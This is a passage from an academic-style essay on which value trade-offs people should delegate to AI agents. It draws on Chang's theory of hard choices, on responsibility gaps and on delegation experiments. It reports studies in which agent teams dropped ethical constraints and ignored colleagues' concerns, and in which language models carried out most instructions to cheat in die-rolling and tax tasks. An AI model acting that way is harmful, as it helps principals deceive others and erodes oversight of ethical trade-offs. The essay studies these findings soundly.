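The ranking is more believable than the ratio. The models were choosing between two states of the world and were not told that the people in the rejected option would die. When the wording makes that explicit, GPT-4o's ratios move much closer to one to one. The triage results are better evidence of what an agent would do, because the model was giving the kind of recommendation people actually ask for.

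### Teams of agents

A default can also change when several agents share a task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, compares a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, on the same twelve tasks. Ten were consulting briefs based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, and two were software projects. Every task set a business goal against an ethical one. For the consulting briefs, ethics meant following principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave.

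With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the single agent. In one brief, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this was predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

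Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap between their ethics scores in the consulting tasks. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also gave single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

The transcripts suggest that the trade-off changed because of how the teams divided the work, even though nobody had told them to care less about ethics. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to delegate work without delegating trade-offs. A manager agent split the task into parts, and any constraint it left out of a part tended to disappear. An agent that was only projecting revenue had no reason to think about borrowers. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

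The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in a software project on treating sepsis. The gap stayed the same size in the other software project, a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. These are all older models now, so the study is better evidence that dividing a task can change its trade-offs than that it usually does.

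### What developers tell agents about asking

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes guidance on when an agent should stop and ask. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to respect standards that users would expect without stating them, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. On long tasks, it wants Claude to avoid delays from waiting for a person where it reasonably can, for example by making a choice that is easy to see and reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

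OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, similarly has models weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of a question. OpenAI also wants agents that act on their own to have an agreed scope of autonomy that specifies which subgoals they may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including time and money spent) and when they have to stop for approval. OpenAI thus relies more on an agreement made beforehand, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment during the task.

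Under both documents, the agent still decides which choices to ask about. Irreversible harm is a sensible reason to ask, but it doesn't identify the trade-offs that principals care about. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but trivial, while a shortlist that leaves out the cycle path is easy to redo but might determine what the city builds.

More detailed rules would help only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec as it stood in 2025. All five broke the rules in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. In some cases, principles conflicted, so any answer would break one of them. In others, very different answers all complied. The three AI models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same principle differently.

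### Which trade-offs can go with the task

Rudner and Douglas are right that doing a task involves making trade-offs, even when an agent does it, but people can delegate a task without delegating every trade-off that matters. Suppose a clinic is sure only that a missed emergency is between two and ten times as bad as a needless visit. If the ratio is two, the clinic should refer patients with at least a 33% chance of an emergency, and if it is ten, those with at least a 9% chance. An agent can refer everyone above 33% and nobody below 9% without knowing the ratio, because every ratio the clinic could accept leads to the same decision for these patients. The agent needs the clinic's judgment only for the patients in between, and the clinic can give it once as a rule or case by case.

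In other tasks, the principal's priorities would change the answer but the principal wouldn't mind which answer they got. Someone who asks for a summary may have a faint preference for four paragraphs over five, and no wish to discuss it. What survives of the separation is therefore a difference of degree. An agent can take over the trade-offs its principal would not care about, and the principal can keep the others by stating them in advance or by being asked. (When a question is worth the interruption is a separate matter.)

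Small trade-offs can add up, though. An agent makes a reasonable choice if it skips one check because the chance of a fault is only 1%. But if it skips a hundred such checks in one project, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault is about 63%. The principal might well care about that, so they need to judge the agent's habit rather than each step. The habit also affects everyone else who uses the same model.

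The agent usually still has to tell the two kinds of trade-off apart. A principal can name the trade-offs they foresee, as the clinic does with its ratio. For the rest, the agent has to guess which ones the principal would want to be asked about. If it wrongly guesses that they wouldn't care about one, they may never learn that there was a choice.

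## The argument from hard choices

Asking a council how much weight to give safety works only if the council has an answer. Councillors choosing between a bridge and a bus depot might agree on every fact and still find neither project better. If the two are not equally good either, the council faces a hard choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people should make such choices themselves, because there is no ranking for an AI agent to find.

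### Chang's argument

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains what makes a choice hard, and her later essay *Human in the Loop!* applies the theory to machines. Together they give an argument with five steps:

1. Some options are on a par. They can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. When options are on a par, there is no ranking to find, however much anyone learns about them.
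3. People can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them reasons they did not have before.
4. A machine that always ranks one option higher, or calls the two equal, misrepresents the values at stake.
5. Machines should therefore recognise hard choices and hand them to people.

Parity sounds odd because people tend to assume that values compare the way weights do, so that one thing must be heavier than another, lighter or equal. Chang thinks a difference in value can have a direction and a size. If one option is better, the difference favours it. If the options are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, there is a real difference that favours neither. This can happen when two options are very different in kind but roughly as good overall, such as a career in law and a career in philosophy for someone suited to both. (Chang reserves "incommensurable" for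 values that share no unit of measurement. Wang and many others use it for any two options that are neither equal nor ranked, which is how the word is used here.)

Most reasons come from facts about the options, such as that law pays better or that philosophy may be more exciting. The third and most unusual step is Chang's claim that when these reasons leave law and philosophy on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose philosophy by putting their will behind one of its features, such as the excitement. She compares this to committing to a partner, whose needs then become reasons for you in a new way. A person can also drift, taking the law job because it is the easiest path or will please their parents, without committing to it. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares people to detectives when there is a best answer to find and to authors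 when there isn't.

Readers who doubt that anyone can create reasons by an act of will can still accept the weaker claim that people sometimes work out what they care about by making a choice. Even the weaker claim is a problem for an agent that tries to learn its principal's priorities beforehand, because the principal may not have worked them out yet.

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory, that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and options on a par have no such numbers. Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of the main ones generally cannot all hold at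 once. Goodman concludes that certain definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before software can apply it. But the conflict between definitions shows only that there is a trade-off, and one definition might still be better than another for a particular employer.

### The small improvement test

The usual evidence for parity is the small improvement test. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Suppose he finds neither option better, then learns that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. If the options had been exactly equal, this would decide the matter in favor of joining. But he would probably be as torn as before, so the options were not equal.

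A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally good.

The city can run the same test by raising the bridge's service score from 40 to 42. The bridge's total becomes 42 + 38w, where w is the weight on safety, and the depot's is still 75 − 25w. The two projects now tie at a weight of about 0.52 instead of 0.54. If the council had a single exact weight of about 0.54, the improved bridge would win by roughly 62.5 to 61.5. But if the council considers any weight from 0.45 to 0.65 reasonable, some reasonable weights still favor the depot and others the bridge, so the choice is as hard as it was before.

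Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, note that Chang developed her theory for a single decision maker, and argue that hard choices become political when people with different interests and unequal power have to make them together. On a council, every member might have a definite weight while the council as a whole has none. A vote could settle a disagreement between members, but it would not help a member who is torn.

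### Ignorance and vagueness

Epistemicists hold that in every hard choice either one option is better or the two are equal, and that the choice is hard only because people do not know which is true. The small improvement test cannot refute this on its own. If the depot is much better than the bridge, two more points of service will not change the ranking, and a council that did not know the ranking before will still not know it.

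Chang has two replies. One concerns matters on which a person is the authority. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but they still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what they could be ignorant of, since the only question is how the desserts taste to them right then. The same could be true of a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, if the question is which hurts less.

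Chang also replies that deciding what to do requires practical certainty, which is less than knowledge. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen light to carry on to work, though you would want to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a hot car. She argues that people can likewise be sure enough that two options are not equal and that neither is better.

The dessert example is persuasive, but a councillor isn't the authority on what is good for the city's residents in the way a diner is on their own taste. Chang extrapolates from desserts to careers and public policy. She also accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, so her case against the epistemicists is weakest for the decisions people would most want to keep making themselves. If the epistemicists are right, one option is better, and a judge of values more skilled than any human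 could in principle identify it. But people would have trouble checking the answer, because by hypothesis they can't tell which option is better.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that hard choices involve vagueness. On this view "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be indeterminate whether the bridge is better than the depot. Chang objects that it would then always be acceptable to settle the matter arbitrarily, which she thinks understates how hard these choices are. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with settling them arbitrarily therefore has little reason to prefer parity to vagueness. The small improvement test is consistent with both views, but Chang's conclusion depends on parity, because an agent could settle a merely vague choice as well as anyone.

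### Wang's version

Wang makes a related argument that starts from how engineers build agents that pursue several objectives, and does not rely on creating reasons by an act of will. Wang identifies two problems.

The first problem, which Wang calls the Identification Problem, is that these agents cannot distinguish hard choices from other choices. A weighted sum gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they score the same. The method therefore cannot represent two options that are neither ranked nor equal.

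Pareto methods, which list the undominated options, don't show which choices are hard, though they seem more promising because they keep both the bridge and the depot on the list. Options can be undominated without the choice being hard. In Wang's deliberately extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated if the objectives are saving lives and eating cake. The frontier also doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. A basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges are both on the frontier, whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

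Wang traces three further difficulties to the Identification Problem. One, the blockage problem, is that developers who want an agent to respect several values have to give it exact weights when no exact weights are correct. This problem can arise without any disagreement or doubt about values. A panel of ethicists could agree, with complete confidence, that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact rate of exchange exists between them. An agent with an exact rate would then be misaligned with all of them.

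The untrustworthiness problem concerns how people see an agent that never finds a choice hard. If Sartre's student had decided at once and without a struggle, we might think something was wrong with him, and Wang expects people to be similarly suspicious of such agents. This is the weakest of the three problems, because an agent that arouses suspicion may still choose well. Wang also accepts that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to recognise hard choices, but argues that AI is different because it is often more general and less closely supervised.

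The unreliability problem affects agents that learn from what people choose. Suppose someone picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. The booking looks the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the data used to align AI systems, which developers generally collect by forcing people to say which of two options they prefer. Developers could add an "incommensurable" button, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell when options were incommensurable rather than equal, or when they were simply unsure. Trained experts might manage it, but they would not represent everyone else.

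Wang's second main problem, the Resolution Problem, would remain even if agents could identify hard choices. In Wang's sense, a person resolves a choice by deliberating until they form a preference they lacked before, and they may change what they want along the way. An agent can toss a coin or fall back on a fixed weight, but neither resolves the choice. Some systems can adjust their own objectives to a limited extent, though only within a framework that people designed. Wang relies here on expert opinion and does not claim to prove that an agent could never resolve a hard choice.

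### Language models

Language models do not obviously fit Wang's description of agents that score options and pick the best. If you ask one about Sartre's student, the answer may well be that the choice is hard, with reasons for each side.

Wang replies that a language model predicts text, and so imitates a decision maker without weighing any objectives of its own. Wang also argues that, even if we treat its answers as decisions, no study has shown that a model can recognise incommensurable options. Economic experiments on language models assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of moral dilemmas test for conflicts between principles, which also occur in easy choices. A model that spreads its probability evenly over two answers might be uncertain, or might rate the options as equal.

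The first of these replies weakens Wang's own argument. If a language model does not weigh objectives, the reasoning about weighted sums and frontiers does not apply to it, and only experiments can show whether it recognises hard choices. Also, if an agent signs the contract for the depot, the city gets the depot whether or not the agent really weighed anything, so the distinction matters little to the city.

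Wang's point about training is stronger. Developers settle trade-offs when they build the reward, a single number that a model learns to maximise. Some developers also give models written principles, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a model still has to trade off values expressed in plain language whenever it applies them to a case.

The experimental results so far are mixed. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) asked models to put one value ahead of another. When the choice was between fairness and privacy, Gemini Flash models and Microsoft's phi-4 gave no clear preference in more than half of their answers. Models can evidently express indecision, although these answers might reflect equality, uncertainty or caution rather than parity. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether leading models could distinguish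 problems that have a determinate answer from those that lack one because information is missing or no solution exists. The models systematically failed. The study did not test for parity, but a model that cannot tell when stated preferences leave a question open seems unlikely to notice when values do.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people allocate donor kidneys. The models matched human judgments when one patient clearly had the stronger moral claim. In several contested cases, most models consistently chose the patient whom most people did not. Chang would expect models to give firm answers where people are divided, but the result could also mean that the models weigh the patients' attributes differently than people do.

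*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives a more general reason to expect difficulty. It argues that language models can make up for incomplete data because truths tend to fit together. Where values conflict in no systematic way, models can infer less from the data they have, so people have to do more of the deliberating.

### An ensemble that can find a choice hard

Wang proposes a way around the Identification Problem, based on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their account, two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each hold one permissible view. An agent could contain such a jury in the form of an ensemble, a group of machine-learning models that each score the options using slightly different weights.

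Suppose the council considers weights on safety from 0.45 to 0.65 permissible. The range is invented to show how the method works with five scorers.

| Weight on safety | Bridge | Depot | Bridge with service raised to 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 58 | 63.75 | 59.1 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 62.5 | 61 |
| 0.55 | 62 | 61.25 | 62.9 |
| 0.60 | 64 | 60 | 64.8 |
| 0.65 | 66 | 58.75 | 66.7 |

Each scorer ranks the bridge and the depot using its own weight. The first two rank the depot higher, and the other three rank the bridge higher. Most ensembles would choose the bridge by majority vote, but Wang's requires unanimity, so it marks the choice as hard. An agent could then ask a person.

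The ensemble passes the small improvement test. All five scorers rate the improved bridge above the original, but the first two still rate the depot above both, so the choice is still hard. A larger improvement would settle it. If the bridge's service score rose above about 50.5, even the scorer with a weight of 0.45 would rate the bridge above the depot. Choosing either project over the car park is still easy, since every scorer rates both far above it. The ensemble can also identify equally good projects, because five different weights can all produce a tie only if two projects have the same safety score and the same service score.

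This improves on a single weight but leaves some of the original difficulty. Someone still has to choose the range, and with a range of 0.55 to 0.65 every scorer would favour the bridge. The limits of the range also seem too exact. If the bridge had 50 points for service, the council would face a hard choice, but with 51 the bridge would be plainly better than the depot. And if each scorer reports only the project it ranks highest, the ensemble, like a single weighted sum, will never select the cycle path. The scorers have to compare projects in pairs to show that choosing between the cycle path and either of the other two is also hard.

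An epistemicist could use the same ensemble but treat the range as uncertainty about a single correct weight. Engineers do something similar in robust optimisation, which Wang distinguishes from the ensemble because it assumes a correct weight exists. The same choices can count as hard on both readings, but the next step may differ. Someone who believes in a correct weight might look for more evidence, which would be pointless if no such weight exists.

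Wang has not tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single scorer. Chang is working on a system with a similar purpose. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, using simplified models, to build software that flags hard choices. In recruitment, for example, the software would ask members of a hiring committee which values matter most to them and use the answer in later rankings. The team is also prototyping an app that takes people through their own hard choices.

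### Picking, choosing and committing

If neither option is better, an agent that takes either one makes no mistake, so delegating the choice would seem to do no harm. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser supplied useful terms for this objection in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* explains that we choose when our preferences between the options determine what we take, and we pick when we are indifferent and take one without a reason. A shopper who wants soup and takes one of several identical tins, because any of them is better than none, is picking.

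People can pick in important matters as well as trivial ones. Ullmann-Margalit later wrote, in the Wissenschaftskolleg's yearbook for 1984/85, that it was unfair to think of picking as limited to small decisions. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking can be just as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances. If that extends to hard choices, the council could let its agent toss a coin between the bridge and the depot.

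Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily suits equal options, but that a coin toss is never "intrinsically permissible" in a hard choice, meaning that nothing about how the options compare could justify it. Being in a hurry might justify a toss, but that reason doesn't come from how the options compare. Wang disagrees about small cases and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, though a toss often seems unfitting in a choice like the student's.

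In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the journalist suggests that forced rankings would do little harm if an AI went wrong only in hard cases. Chang answers with the example of well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. None of these choices need be bad, but a child who followed the parents' advice on everything would give up some agency and become the person the parents wanted.

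A better prediction would not remove this loss. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's view that a machine might predict which option a person would commit to, but that its values and the person's will diverge if the person never commits. This explains what seemed wrong with the agent that correctly predicted its owner's decision about a parent's care home. On Chang's account, the decision would have been right for the owner partly because the owner made it.

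Chang shows convincingly what people can lose by handing over a hard choice, but not that handing it over is irrational. She says that drifting is a rational response, and a council that accepts whatever its agent picks looks much like a council that drifts. So to conclude that people should keep hard choices, we must also assume that committing is worth the trouble in the case at hand. This is plausible for a career, a marriage or what a city stands for, but much less so for most of the hard choices in a week of errands, where people already drift happily.

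Picking can also do harm when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose it has planned the improved bridge, with 42 points for service. It switches to the depot, which is no mistake because neither is better. Later it switches from the depot to the original bridge, with 40 points, which is no mistake for the same reason. The city has lost two points of service and gained nothing. The agent can avoid this by keeping track of the options it has turned down and never accepting anything worse than one of them.

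Agents also seldom pick at random. If a hundred cities faced this choice and tossed coins, about half would build bridges. If they all used an agent with a default weight of 0.5, they would all build depots. No city would have made a mistake, but one developer's default would have determined all hundred choices.

### Decisions too fast to hand back

Even when committing is worthwhile, people may not have time to do it. Wang concedes that they cannot make every hard choice an agent faces. Driving may involve many such choices, since a car constantly trades a little risk to one person against risk to another or against delay. Handing each one to the passenger would defeat the purpose of a driverless car and could cause accidents. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military uses, and suggests concentrating on agents that decide less often or less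 quickly.

People can still commit in advance. A legislature could decide how cars should distribute risk on the road, much as policymakers can choose among undominated rules for allocating livers, and the software would then apply that decision in a fraction of a second. This also partly answers the blockage problem, because a council can commit to a weight of 0.6 even if it is not the uniquely correct weight. That would be a human commitment, as Chang requires, at least for the kinds of case people had in mind when they made it.

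Wang sees two possibilities for cases that nobody foresaw and that leave no time to ask. The agent could pick arbitrarily, or developers could give it the ability to resolve hard choices by revising its own objectives. Wang does not decide between them. An agent that resolved its choices might be easier to hold accountable than one that picked arbitrarily, if it makes sense to hold agents accountable. But an agent that could revise its objectives might also adopt ones that nobody wanted, and people would find its decisions harder to interpret. Giving agents this ability would not satisfy Chang either, because the agent would have made the commitment instead of the council.

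## The arguments from responsibility, authorship and legitimacy

In many trade-offs, one option is better given what the people concerned care about, and a good AI agent could find it. People still have reasons to make these decisions themselves that don't depend on who would decide better. Someone may have to answer for the trade-off, making the decision may be valuable to the person who makes it, and people affected by a public trade-off may be entitled to a say in it.

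### Responsibility gaps

The argument from responsibility has five steps:

1. When a trade-off costs someone something important, somebody should answer for it, by giving reasons and by taking the blame if the reasons were bad.
2. An AI agent cannot answer for anything in this sense.
3. People can answer only for what they had enough control over.
4. Nobody has enough control over what a learning agent decides.
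5. So nobody answers for a trade-off that such an agent makes, and people should make it themselves.

The claims about control come from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Responsibility for a machine normally passes from maker to operator along with the manual, which tells the operator what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because no manual can specify what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a meeting at great cost. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap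 and thinks society will have to face it because giving up learning machines is not realistic.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers built it to make its own decisions, the commander who sent it out did not pick the target, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. A just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

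The responsibility gap is narrower for trade-offs than for machine behaviour in general, as another of Matthias's examples shows. A system looks for cancer cells in biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias argues that nobody is to blame for a particular false alarm. But while the machine made the mistaken prediction, its makers chose the trade-off and can explain why.

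An agent's defaults often have no such author. For example, researchers had to infer the cost ratios of the models that triaged patients. The argument is strongest if no developer chose such a ratio and no clinic knew about it, because then nobody can give reasons for it.

The usual reply is that whoever delegates stays answerable. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Employers already answer for much of what their staff do at work without controlling each act. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) similarly argues that delegation in organizations redistributes responsibility without removing it.

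Accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an agent does ensures that someone can be blamed and made to pay compensation, but it doesn't supply reasons for the agent's decisions. Suppose a manager has accepted responsibility for an agent that approves staff leave, and an employee asks why a colleague got the week of the school holidays. "I take full responsibility" doesn't answer the question. The manager could answer by explaining the rule the agent followed, for example that parents of young children get priority in August, and why the rule is fair. A manager who has judged the rule can do this without having seen the two requests, but not if the agent ranked them by a standard of its own. The argument from responsibility therefore gives people a reason to judge the trade-off at some level, but it doesn't require them to make every decision individually.

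### People who absorb the blame

An organization can also nominally satisfy the demand for an answerable person by putting someone at the end of the process who has little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

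One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on them. But because of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the instruments were confusing.

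A loan officer who signs off on an agent's decisions could be in the same position. An officer who confirms 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the agent has been giving too little weight to how a refusal affects applicants with irregular incomes, the officer's name is on each of those refusals. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that a reviewer needs incentives to challenge a system as well as time and information. A bank that rates its officers by the number of cases they close gives them a reason not to object.

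Real checking is possible, but it uses up much of what the bank hoped to save. Matthias dismissed the idea of having an expert verify every diagnosis because a hospital with enough experts to do that would not need the machine. It would usually be fairer to hold responsible the people who chose the agent, its weights and the officer's caseload, since they had the control.

### Vague goals

Principals can also use delegation to avoid facing what they are asking for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting all ten rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

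The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three gave instructions to a simple program. The second group wrote a rule for what to report after each number. The third chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on. The fourth group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

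| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the three program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

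The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured how much people over-reported, and a shift towards full cheating with the vaguer controls. Random settings could also produce some of these results, but they wouldn't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated when only 5% did so in person.

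Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can get the dishonest result without having to spell it out. This complicates the hope that principals can set the weights and leave the rest to an agent. Participants used the dial to set how much weight profit had against accuracy, so they made the trade-off themselves, but they could do it without picturing a false report. Someone who sets an agent's weights should therefore see how the agent would act on them in a few particular cases before approving them.

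In later experiments people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of them, by their own description, asked for some cheating on the die rolls. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% in the die-rolling task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But people who want something dishonest done have traditionally had to find somebody willing to do it, and an obedient AI agent removes that obstacle.

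Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had money to share tended to pick human agents who would give away the least. So people also use human intermediaries to avoid uncomfortable choices, and how the principal gives instructions seems to matter at least as much as whether the agent is a machine.

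### The value of deciding for oneself

The argument from authorship concerns what people lose when an agent decides for them, even if it decides well:

1. Making one's own decisions has value apart from the results.
2. People find out what they value partly by making decisions.
3. If an agent makes a decision, the person gets neither benefit from it.
4. So people have a reason to keep a decision even when an agent would choose just as well.

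In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2022) defends the first claim by arguing that well-being consists mainly of engaging successfully in worthwhile pursuits, which nobody can do passively. If well-being were only pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. On the second claim, Tasioulas says that people "express and develop their tastes and characters" when they choose between reasonable paths. Chang's view that a commitment can create reasons is a stronger version of the same thought.

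Economists have measured how much people will give up to keep the right to make a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised the standard experiment, and Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated it with students in France and Japan. A principal and an agent each choose a risky project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal also sets the minimum effort the agent must choose for her to hand over the decision. Only one player's choices take effect, and that player pays for the effort.

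In one of the games, the principal gets 220 points if her favourite project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if either fails. Suppose she chooses an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points. Keeping the decision is then worth 135 points to her on average:

0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 135.

If the agent decides and chooses effort e, she expects 100 + 0.9e points. That exceeds 135 once e reaches 39, so if she cared only about her average winnings, she would hand over the decision at 39. If she instead demands an effort of 60, she is asking for an expected 154 points in exchange for something worth 135.

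She might demand 60 because of how she feels about risk. To allow for this, the researchers later asked each principal to price pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair had the same odds and payoffs as keeping the decision, and the other had those of handing it over at the minimum effort she had demanded. She didn't know that the lotteries came from her own choices, and they gave her nothing to decide. If she had cared only about the money, the two prices would have been equal. Any extra value she put on the second lottery is the compensation she had demanded for giving up the decision itself.

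That compensation averaged 27 points among Bartling and colleagues' Swiss participants. In France and Japan, Ferreira and colleagues found that principals valued the lotteries from handing over the decision 13% to 25% more than those from keeping it. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) closely replicated the original result in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* and found no overall difference between individuals and teams, so committees may be just as reluctant as individuals to hand over decisions.

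Ferreira and colleagues also replaced the human agent with a computer program in some sessions. If people mainly disliked being subject to someone else's will, or enjoyed having power over another person, the premium should have disappeared. It stayed at about 37 points in France, worth roughly 90 euro cents, and 41 in Japan. The researchers concluded that people wanted to see their own decision carried out. This suggests that the premium would apply to AI agents too, although the program in the experiment chose its effort at random, so participants had no reason to trust it.

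The experiments support the claim that people value deciding for themselves, but they don't bear on the claim about self-discovery, because every principal chose a project and an effort level before learning whose choices would count. Principals paid to have their own decisions carried out, and they would have done the thinking either way. Paying for something also shows only that people want it, not that it is good for them.

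### How much the value varies

People's worries about what they would lose by delegating seem to have a modest influence on what they want agents to do. Wheeler and colleagues asked survey respondents how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do a task completely. They also asked how much of the task respondents would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each respondent rated one task in each of nine areas of life.

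After the researchers adjusted for other factors, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale predicted a drop of 0.077 in the amount people wanted to automate. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" predicted a drop of about 0.3, while going from no trust to complete trust predicted a rise of about 1.9. The amount people wanted to automate did not clearly depend on how much a task's results mattered to their long-term well-being or identity.

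The model may understate the effect of worry because it also adjusted for how far people wanted the AI to lead. If worry makes people want the AI to lead less, the adjustment removes part of that effect. The respondents were also answering questions about imagined cases, and 62% had a positive attitude towards AI. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that concern about fulfilment is the main thing holding people back.

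The answers varied widely by area. About 10% of responses about travel favored AI doing none of the task, compared with 32% of those about mental health and emotional support. This fits the best reply to the argument from authorship, that the value of deciding varies between decisions and may be small for most of them. It isn't direct evidence for that reply, since people also trusted AI least with mental health. If the laboratory premium carried over to choosing a phone contract that saves $40, even a premium of 25% would be only $10, which many people would gladly give up to avoid an hour of comparing contracts.

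Other evidence suggests that the value of deciding for oneself does not always depend on the stakes. In later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said, after trying both doing a task and delegating it, that they would rather do it themselves in future. The task was rolling a die for a few cents, which gave them little chance to express their character, so some may have found delegating more trouble than it was worth.

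Keeping only the decisions that matter most also has a drawback, because people may learn what they care about from small choices, such as which books to read or how to spend a free Saturday. Someone who left all of these to an agent might know less about their own priorities when deciding whether to change careers. None of these studies tests that possibility, which would take years of observation. For now, the argument from authorship gives people a good reason to keep decisions they find meaningful, but a weak reason to keep the rest.

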